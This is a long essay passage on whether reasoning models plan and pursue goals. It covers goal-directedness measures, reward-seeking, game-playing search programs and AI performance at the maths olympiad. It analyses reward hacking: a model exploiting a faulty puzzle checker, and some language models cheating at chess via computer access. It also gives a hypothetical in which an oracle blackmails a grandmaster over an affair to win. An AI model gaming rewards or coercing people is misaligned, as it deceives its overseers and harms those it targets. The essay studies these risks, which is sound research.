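They also proved that the result does not hold for agents that aim only at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, so we can learn nothing useful about P from its choices. A reasoning model is not myopic in this narrow sense, since RLVR rewards it for the final answer it reaches after a long chain of thought.

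Other assumptions fit reasoning models less well. These models sample tokens at random and often lack relevant information. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to randomised agents and partly hidden environments, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. For randomised agents, the extension requires δ to be below one half. It still assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which fails if the state is all the text a model has written so far, because the model can then never return to an earlier state.

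The conclusion is also weaker than the phrase "world model" suggests. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the phrase for everything from video generators to learned simulators. In this theorem, it means that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would have a world model in that sense, but it would not plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning. The critics can conclude that a general and capable agent has the knowledge that planning requires, but they still need a separate argument that it plans.

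### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Behaviour can also provide more or less evidence of a goal, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a way to score it. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction over assuming random choice. For a single choice among k options it is

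MEG = max over β of E[ log q_β(d | s) ] − log(1/k), where q_β(d | s) is proportional to exp(β·U(d, s))

Here s is what the system observes, d is its choice, and U(d, s) is the expected value of that choice under the goal in question. β measures how reliably the system picks the better option, and MEG uses the value of β that best predicts the system's choices.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because a negative β predicts that behaviour perfectly.

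MEG is a behavioural measure, so it cannot distinguish a 24-puzzle solver that searches from one that looks the answer up. Both score the natural logarithm of 7,680, about 8.9, if they always pick the one correct expression out of 7,680. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes one measures. With a strange enough utility function, every deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

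Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead defines goal-directedness by whether a system looks near-optimal for many simple reward functions. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure can be objective, since a score only shows how well some formal model fits the system. That seems right, but useful comparisons are still possible. Once someone chooses the cheese as the candidate goal, there is more evidence that the second mouse is pursuing it than that the first is.

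Perhaps the first mouse wants the cheese just as much but has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

where R is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the score from random choices, and R_able is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose random choices build a tower 15 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Then GD is 2/3.

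To estimate R_able, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. One task was to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. They first asked each model to find the height of a block, then simulated how well it would build if it measured just as accurately throughout the full task. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks.

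Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still used most of their ability in another task when a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them equally often. All the models in the study's results date from early 2025 or before. None are reasoning models, because the ones the researchers tried kept inventing the environment's replies.

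*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of test to OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a full text map of each grid and had to move around walls to a goal square. It did worse on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. The model therefore did well on the behavioural test, at least in small, fully visible grids.

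For the structural test, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The reconstruction was blurry, but usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were correct on the reconstructed one, so many of the model's failures may come from representing the grid inaccurately rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

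This shows that information about the goal is present and agrees with what the model does, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the places where they had read the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain tokens. Passing on structure would require a clearer link between the map and the model's choice of moves.

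### Whether reward becomes the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a model trained by reinforcement learning need not have reward as its goal, even though the training maximises average reward. In Turner's account, reward shapes the agent during training. The result may be a habit, or an aim such as solving the puzzle, and neither has to involve any thought of reward.

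Turner's test is what a system does when doing the task and getting the reward require different actions. A "reward optimizer" reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a faulty checker for the 24 puzzle might reject fractions but accept the bare number 24. A reward optimizer that knows about the fault would print "24", while a model that aims to solve the puzzle would print 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4) and lose the reward.

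Both models would do the same thing on ordinary training problems. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a game-playing agent whose reward came from a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. *Two Notions of a Goal* distinguishes a target state, which guides action, from a success metric, which guides learning. After training stops, only target states still have an effect, and the coin example shows how much they can differ from the metric.

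The best reply is that training could still make reward the model's goal, even though it need not. Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without using a model of the environment to plan. These include the usual RLVR algorithms. But a simple algorithm like this can produce a system that plans, much as evolution produced people. If that system also understands how its training works, it can work out what will earn reward in an unfamiliar situation. Whenever the checker is faulty, a model that aims to solve the puzzle loses reward and training weakens that aim, whereas a model that aims for reward still earns it. Christiano expects trouble for a similar reason.

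The reply identifies a pressure towards seeking reward, but it may be weak. If checkers are rarely wrong, a model that just tries to solve puzzles will seldom lose reward by doing so. Whether models seek reward is therefore an empirical question, and a model's own words may not answer it. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner points out that even a chain of thought that mentions getting higher reward is ambiguous about the model's main motivation. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, published a method for measuring reward-seeking.

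### Goals from the prompt and goals a model carries

The target of 24 is a prompted goal, meaning that it comes from the prompt. If the next prompt requests 30, a good solver will drop 24 and aim for 30, and it may search just as hard. A carried goal is one that the model brings to every prompt. Getting reward would be an example. Claims 1 to 3, about search, invention and managed search, could be true of a model that has only prompted goals. The stronger version of claim 5 requires carried goals, because a prompted goal disappears when the instructions change.

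A measure of goal-directedness can miss a goal that comes from an instruction. Suppose someone tells a mouse to fetch the cheese in half the trials and to avoid it in the other half. An observer who ignores the instructions will see a mouse moving at random and score its goal-directedness as zero, however well it obeys. MacDermott and colleagues note that the measured outcome must therefore include the instruction. Everitt and colleagues measured only goals given in the prompt, but suggest that other aims could interfere. For example, developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short, which would discourage them from taking repeated measurements.

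Arghal and colleagues found behaviour that could reflect a goal carried over from training. When they removed the door from the grid but left the now useless key, GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. Of the moves that were not optimal, 75% went towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model collected the key 67% of the time, and it reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% when there was no key. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

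A habit of moving towards keys would explain these numbers just as well. To show that the model has a goal of collecting keys, experimenters would need to put obstacles in front of the keys, make the model give up more to reach them, and tell it to leave them alone. If it still found ways to get them, it would have a goal by the behavioural test, and that goal would not have come from the prompt.

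## Game-playing programs as the model of what planning looks like

Programs that play board games plan with a search procedure that programmers wrote, so anyone can see which moves a program examined, how it evaluated each and why it played the one it did. This makes them a useful standard for reasoning models, because one can check whether a reasoning model has anything that does the job of each part of the planner.

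### Deep Blue's game tree

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It searched a game tree, in which the current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each possible reply branches again. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so two moves by each side give about 30^4, or 810,000, lines of play. Because no program can follow every line to the end of the game, Deep Blue stopped at some depth, estimated how good each position there was, and worked back to the root by assuming that each side would choose its best move.

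A chess program can safely skip many branches by using a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has already found a decent move and is checking another. If one of the opponent's replies to the second move wins the program's queen for nothing, the program can reject that move without looking at the other replies.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes chess chips with three parts: a move generator, an evaluation function and a search control. The evaluation function recognised over 8,000 features of a position, such as the safety of the king. In its longer searches during the 1997 match, the system averaged 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could cover all lines to a depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately. It typically gave up two moves of this general depth to look further along forcing lines, in which one side keeps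 making threats that allow only one good answer. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team thought the search was already good enough and spent most of the next year on the evaluation function.

### AlphaZero's guided search

DeepMind replaced the handmade evaluation with a neural network. Its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after learning partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

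The network takes a position and produces two things: a probability p for each move, and a value v, which estimates the result of the game. A procedure called Monte-Carlo tree search uses both. It runs many short simulations, each starting from the current position and moving down the tree. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule for choosing a branch. In position s, the simulation follows the move a with the highest

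Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through that move so far. N is the number of times simulations have tried it, and the sum is the total number of visits to all the moves from s. P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search updates the average for every move that led there.

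Suppose there are three moves, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1, let values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and let untried moves start with Q = 0. The first simulation tries A, and the network values the result at 0.1. A's score is now 0.1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.40, which is still the highest, so the second simulation follows A again and tries the opponent's most promising reply. The network values that position at −0.5, which lowers A's average to −0.2. The third simulation therefore tries B, which the network values at 0.3.

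| Visits so far | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next move to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| A, A | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B |
| A, A, B | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B |

The network rated A above B, but the search shifted to B because of the positions it reached after A. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The search also supplies the training data. If 800 simulations visit A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times, their shares are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. Training then moves the network's probabilities for that position from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards these shares. In the notation of Silver and colleagues, it reduces

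l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the actual result of the game and π_a is the share for move a. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets. RLVR has an equivalent of z, the reward at the end, but nothing like π, which gives AlphaZero a separate lesson for each position.

AlphaZero's selective search worked very well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and that it won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. A recent textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), credits it as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. AlphaZero shifted its effort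 towards promising lines, as a strong solver should under claim 3, but it did so using a formula that people wrote and that stayed the same throughout the game.

### Searching in a learned model

AlphaZero still needed the exact rules to work out what each move led to. MuZero, its 2019 successor, learned a model to use in their place. One network turns the current position into a list of numbers, a second takes this list and a possible move and produces the list for the next step, and a third uses a list to predict move probabilities and a value. The tree search runs on these lists and uses the real rules only to find the legal moves in the current position.

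In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict rewards, values and good moves, without requiring it to store enough information to redraw the board. The resulting program matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even when the searches were 100 times longer than those in training. A planner's model of the world can therefore be accurate about what matters for planning without closely resembling the world, so researchers who fail to find a recognisable board inside a network have not shown that it doesn't plan.

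Searching during play helped only slightly in Atari games, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. A version that used only the network's move probabilities still played well. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. When they replaced the search-based training with a standard method that didn't use search, the final score on Ms. Pac-Man was much lower. A solver that needs search to learn a skill may therefore need very little search to use it.

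### What removing the search costs

Removing search weakens play most in Go. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament both with search and as a raw network that played its most probable move. They measured strength in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The raw network was rated 3,055, and the full program, with five seconds a move, was rated 5,185. Under the usual Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind would win about one game in 200,000, which is too rare to check in a tournament.

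The raw network was still a strong player. It came within 100 points of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, and that version used search. Comparing play with and without search may also exaggerate how much the search adds, because the raw player used only the network's move probabilities, not its value estimates.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compares chess programs in a way that separates the two. The comparison includes Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, and the paper's own network, which runs no tree search.

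| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, values only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, values only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Searchless network, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
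| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Search adds 440 rating points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's. These are big gains, but Leela without search comes close to AlphaZero with search, so a better network can make up for much of the missing search.

### Grandmaster chess without a tree search

The best-known example of strong play without search is a chess network trained by Ruoss and colleagues. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. It plays by scoring each legal move and picking the best. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Memorization cannot explain this,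 since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions used to test the network were in that data.

It rated only 2,299 against other programs on the same site. It also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves looked certain to win, it could switch between winning plans because it had no record of which one it had been following. The researchers dealt with this by letting Stockfish, which does search, choose the move whenever the top five all scored above 99%, so some of the endings were played with the help of search.

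The network is also a weaker counterexample than the word "searchless" suggests. It scores every legal move and picks the highest, which is Karnofsky's loop run one move deep, so it does compare options by predicted outcome. It also learned its predictions from Stockfish, a search program that took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor to produce the training data. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela team, describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network.

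Leela's later network BT4 is a cleaner case, because it outputs move probabilities directly without scoring the moves one by one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that it plays at grandmaster level in a single pass through the network. But self-play with tree search produced its training data, and researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside chess networks. These results rule out the version of claim 1 in which a strong player must run a visible search at every move, though the search could still be hidden in the network or have been completed during training.

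### Putting search into a language model

A language model can also do the jobs of a game program's separate parts. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on text records of chess and three other board games. Given a position in text, the model could list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning with each, and write out the position that follows a move.

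In the external version, an ordinary program ran the tree search and got all of these from the model, so in chess it needed no separate copy of the rules. The model alone had an estimated chess rating of 2,923, which rose to 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and 3,209 with 2,000. The ratings with search are overstated, because those versions were too slow to play under the time limits used for the rating scale.

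In the internal version, the model wrote out the whole search itself in one stretch of text. Schultz and colleagues fine-tuned it on game trees written line by line, with the moves, their values, the replies and the final choice. The larger the tree they allowed it, the better it played. In one example, its first estimates favoured the wrong move, but it found the only winning move by following the top three lines one step further.

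This proves that a single stream of tokens can contain a real tree search, which people wonder about when they read a reasoning model's chain of thought. But the researchers taught this model the format and specified the tree's width and depth in each prompt, and RLVR does neither. The model had also learned only from games and could not hold a conversation.

General-purpose language models have been much worse at chess. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu wrote in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) that leading reasoning models still often made illegal moves or simple blunders. Their example was a 2025 exhibition tournament that OpenAI's o3 won, and newer models may well play better. They knew of no language model that had reached competition standard by reasoning in words. Stockfish was rated 3,652 that month, though on a different scale from the Lichess ratings.

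They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on chess, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with rewards from a chess engine. Examples that gave only the best move led to the strongest play, but after reinforcement learning the model's written reasoning often disagreed with the move it chose, so it did not seem to use the text to choose moves. Examples that gave a whole line of best play led to about equally strong play, with reasoning that matched the move. Examples that spelled out an alpha-beta search in words made the model worse, perhaps because they contained few useful moves and a lot of repetitive wording. A model can therefore improve under verifiable rewards whether or not its written reasoning guides its choices.

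### Why planning at chess has been harmless

Chess programs plan far better than people, and none has tried to acquire more computers. An optimistic explanation is that planning itself isn't dangerous. AlphaZero has the exact rules and a score that follows from them, so its criterion matches what its users want. Armstrong and Bostrom worried about solutions that meet a criterion in a way users don't want, but chess users want any checkmate reached by legal moves. More computation just produces better chess. If this is right, other problems with exact rules, such as formal proof, should be safe for the same reason.

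A more worrying explanation is that the program is harmless because it models only the board. AlphaZero's chess network can output 4,672 moves, and the program sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero. It cannot plan to upset its opponent, because its model leaves out the opponent's feelings and it can only make chess moves. One reader of the LessWrong argument about curing cancer and winning at chess imagined giving the same goal, winning a chess game, to an oracle with wider knowledge. To beat a grandmaster, the oracle suggests asking him about his trip to Madrid, where he had an affair. The grandmaster realises that the affair could be exposed and loses on purpose.

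Both explanations fit the record of chess programs. The record is good evidence against the idea that strong search is enough to make a system seek power. It is much less informative about a reasoning model, which has been trained on text about chess servers, operating systems and human weaknesses before it is given its first puzzle. The model still has this knowledge when its task is closed. Some language models with access to the computer running a chess game have cheated instead of continuing to play.

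MuZero also shows that strong planning does not require people to write down the rules. But its designers still supplied the possible actions and the score. A system that learned a model of the wider world could plan just as well without either limit.

### The parts of a planner, and what RLVR supplies

The game programs differ in many details, but they all have parts that do five jobs.

| Part | In AlphaZero | In RLVR |
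|---|---|---|
| **Candidate generator**, which proposes steps | The rules list the legal moves and the network gives them probabilities. | Supplied. The policy proposes tokens, and during training it writes several attempts at each problem. |
| **Model**, which predicts what a step leads to | The rules. In MuZero, a learned network. | Not supplied. Adding a token to a text is trivial, but no separate part predicts where a line of reasoning will lead. |
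| **Evaluator**, which judges how good a result is | The value network, which can judge any position. | Supplied in training only. The verifier judges finished attempts. |
| **Allocation of effort**, which decides what to examine next | The selection rule. | Not supplied within an attempt. People set the number of attempts per problem. |
| **Stopping rule**, which ends the search | A fixed number of simulations or a time limit. | Partly supplied. People set a maximum length, and below it the model determines when to answer. |

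The most interesting missing part is the evaluator. The second network in proximal policy optimisation resembles AlphaZero's v, but its predictions are used to adjust the policy, not to choose between lines of reasoning. Developers can add the missing parts when the model answers, as OpenAI did when it had o1 make 1,000 attempts and then ranked them. Google DeepMind also did this in AlphaProof, which adapts AlphaZero's design to mathematical proof.

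Without such additions, a reasoning model that plans must have learned to do the missing jobs itself, in its text or in its internal computation. Researchers can test for each job separately. To test for evaluation, they can check whether the model's estimate of how promising a half-finished approach is predicts whether the approach succeeds.

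## Olympiad mathematics from AlphaProof to proofs in ordinary language

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary-school students. Contestants sit two four-and-a-half-hour exams, each with three problems, and must write complete proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems went from just missing a gold medal to a perfect score. The best system of 2024 ran an explicit tree search over the steps of a proof. By 2026, a language model could solve all six problems without a separate search program.

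### AlphaProof and the 2024 contest

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game. It works in the proof language Lean, where a position is the list of statements that still need a proof. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the list, for example by rewriting an equation or splitting a claim into cases. Lean computes the result of each tactic and rejects any that break its rules, and AlphaProof wins when the list is empty.

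*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's search, which is modelled on AlphaZero's and uses a network with 3 billion parameters to propose six tactics at a time. If a tactic splits a claim into three cases, AlphaProof must prove all three, whereas a chess player needs only one good move.

Very few problems existed in Lean, so the team fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) says that the team started with about a million problems, and Nature Asia (2025) says that these became 80 million formal statements. Some translations were presumably wrong, but AlphaProof could learn from those too, because it spent about half its attempts trying to disprove statements.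 People also wrote the rules for dividing up effort during training. AlphaProof began with 250 simulations on a problem and got 17% more after each failure, up to a limit of 16,000, reached after 27 failures.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after it received the question. It generated millions of variants of the problem, tried to prove them, and learned from each success until it could prove the original. A variant might, for example, restrict a claim about all whole numbers to the even ones. The tree search selects among proof steps by their outcomes, and the training selects among versions of the network in the same way. Both happen while the system is working on the new problem, so they pass the structural test for planning even if past training is not counted.

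Hubert and colleagues also measured how much the extra work helped on past IMO problems. The times are per problem. A TPU is Google's AI chip.

| Computing time | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Tree search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Tree search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Tree search plus training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
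| 500 TPU-days | Tree search plus training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

With only two minutes of search on one chip, AlphaProof solved almost half of the algebra problems, so most of what it needed for those must already have been in the network. Running the tree search 360 times as long added 23 percentage points in number theory but only 2 in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Scores are higher still in the rows with training on variants, but those rows also use at least 100 times more computing time than the row above them, so we can't tell from the table how much the training itself contributed.

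At the 2024 IMO, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it, and AlphaProof did not find these answers by itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, generated hundreds of candidate answers, and this produced the right answer to all four. A reader quoted this explanation from the published paper in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, an online discussion opened by one of AlphaProof's developers, Wieser (2025).

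AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Its language model suggests points and lines to add to the diagram, and its symbolic engine works out what follows from them. AlphaProof's three problems took up to three days, far beyond the contest's time limit.

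The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions and gave them 28 points, one short of gold. Both combinatorics problems remained unsolved. AlphaProof had the right answer to one, but its search found no proof. Combinatorics problems often depend on one clever arrangement or picture, which may be hard to reach through small formal steps.

### Gold in 2025 without a proof checker

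In July 2025 an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. Neither used a proof checker such as Lean to check its steps during the exam.

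According to Google's announcement, quoted at length in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Deep Think explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering, so the search had not moved into a single chain of thought. Google had trained the model with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. It also gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on approaching IMO problems.

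OpenAI disclosed less. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model had no tools or internet access and that the company had not used a narrow method built for the task. Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* adds that the system explored many lines of reasoning at once, at a high cost that OpenAI did not reveal. Nobody outside the companies knows how many lines each system explored or how it chose among them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work happened within one line.

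Experiments with public models suggest that a procedure outside the model could greatly affect its results. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests, found that the models it evaluated scored below 40% on the same problems. But another team reached the gold-medal level with publicly available models by having them repeatedly check and revise their own proofs. The models already had much of the necessary knowledge, and checking and revising helped them use it.

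The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. Some people involved in the contest were unhappy with the process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes and discuss the marks with one another. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by someone who attended, calls the phrase "officially graded" a misrepresentation at best. These complaints about the marking are fair, but neither source identifies an error in the proofs, which both companies published.

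Neither system solved problem 6, and the announcements gave no reason. The problem is to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The obvious arrangement leaves a diagonal uncovered and takes 2n − 2 tiles on an n × n grid, or 4,048 for n = 2025. No arrangement uses fewer on grids of side 2 or 3, but a 4 × 4 grid can be done with 5 tiles instead of 6, by placing four dominoes like a pinwheel around a 2 × 2 tile. The minimum for n = 2025 is 2,112.

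A solver that extends the obvious pattern ends up trying to prove something false, because a better arrangement exists. The solver has to find that arrangement and then prove that no other beats it. At least five contestants did both, since the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that five got full marks. The problem was in combinatorics, like the two that AlphaProof had failed to solve.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that problem 6 was far harder than the other five, which were no harder than problems that models had solved before. Deep Think had already solved a problem from the 2025 United States olympiad with a difficulty rating of 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was public before the IMO, solved one of the 2025 IMO problems, rated 25, when it could submit the best of four attempts. On this view, the systems won gold by more reliably solving problems of a difficulty that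 models could already handle. The difficulty of problem 6 would explain why they missed it without assuming that they lacked search, since more search helps little if none of the candidates contains the right idea.

### The Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast

The 2025 results also settled a forecast by Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had argued about planning. They discussed the IMO in November 2021, and Christiano published their predictions in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, though he had spent less time on his estimate.

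The terms were slightly imprecise. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano had used similar words early in their conversation. Christiano later explained, in comments reproduced on Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he meant an AI that was built before the contest and could win gold. The systems of July 2025 satisfied both versions, so Yudkowsky won.

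Yudkowsky won narrowly. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, but he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. This earns him log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, the credit Christiano had offered in advance. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits.

Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these contests, and here the outcome favoured him. To avoid arguments, he fixed a rule for picking the hardest problem. It would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it would be problem 3. In 2024 the rule selected problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve, although it did solve the problem that contestants found hardest. In 2025 the rule selected the tiling problem.

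Neither forecast depended on how the AI would work, so a tree search in Lean, a single chain of thought or a huge memory of tricks would all have counted. Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which is a change in his view of timing. Someone could accept that Yudkowsky predicted the pace of progress better and still agree with Christiano that a system can give good answers without wanting anything.

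### Full marks in 2026

At the 2026 contest, several models solved all six problems. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported a score of 42 for dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* also reported full marks for a Huawei model, and quoted RedNote as saying that its score came from the IMO's official judging process. These reports contain little about how the systems found their proofs, but two other results are much more informative about where the search took place.

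In one of them the search is completely explicit. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe an official entry built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It used three versions of the model and no proof checker, tools or internet access. For each problem it followed these steps:

1. The three versions write 384 attempted proofs, using eight prompts that encourage different strategies, such as looking for a counterexample or proving smaller results first.
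2. Two of the versions judge each proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments call it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the best, adds the judges' criticisms, and has the models write 192 revised proofs. It judges these too, and continues for at most eight rounds.
4. The models mark the finalists from 0 to 7, as IMO graders would, and the system submits the proof with the highest average.

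Official graders gave the entry 30 points, one above the gold threshold. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6. It had generated about 707 million tokens by the time it had found all six proofs it submitted. The researchers let it continue after the contest, and it found a better proof for problem 6 after nearly eight and a half hours of search. Independent mathematicians gave that proof 4 points out of 7.

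Moshkov and colleagues also ran the system on 30 other problems, 20 of them previously unpublished. Accepted proofs earned 91 of 210 points after the first round and 167 after the third. In a separate test with one version of the model, doubling the first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the score only from 87 to 92. The tests differ in other ways, but they suggest that the system gained much more from judging its proofs and revising the promising ones than it would have from more independent attempts. This is good evidence for claim 1, at least for a model of this strength.

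The judging was imperfect, as claim 4, about unintended solutions, predicts. One of the 25 proofs that the system accepted on these problems received full marks in all 16 judgments but was worthless. It relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its answer.

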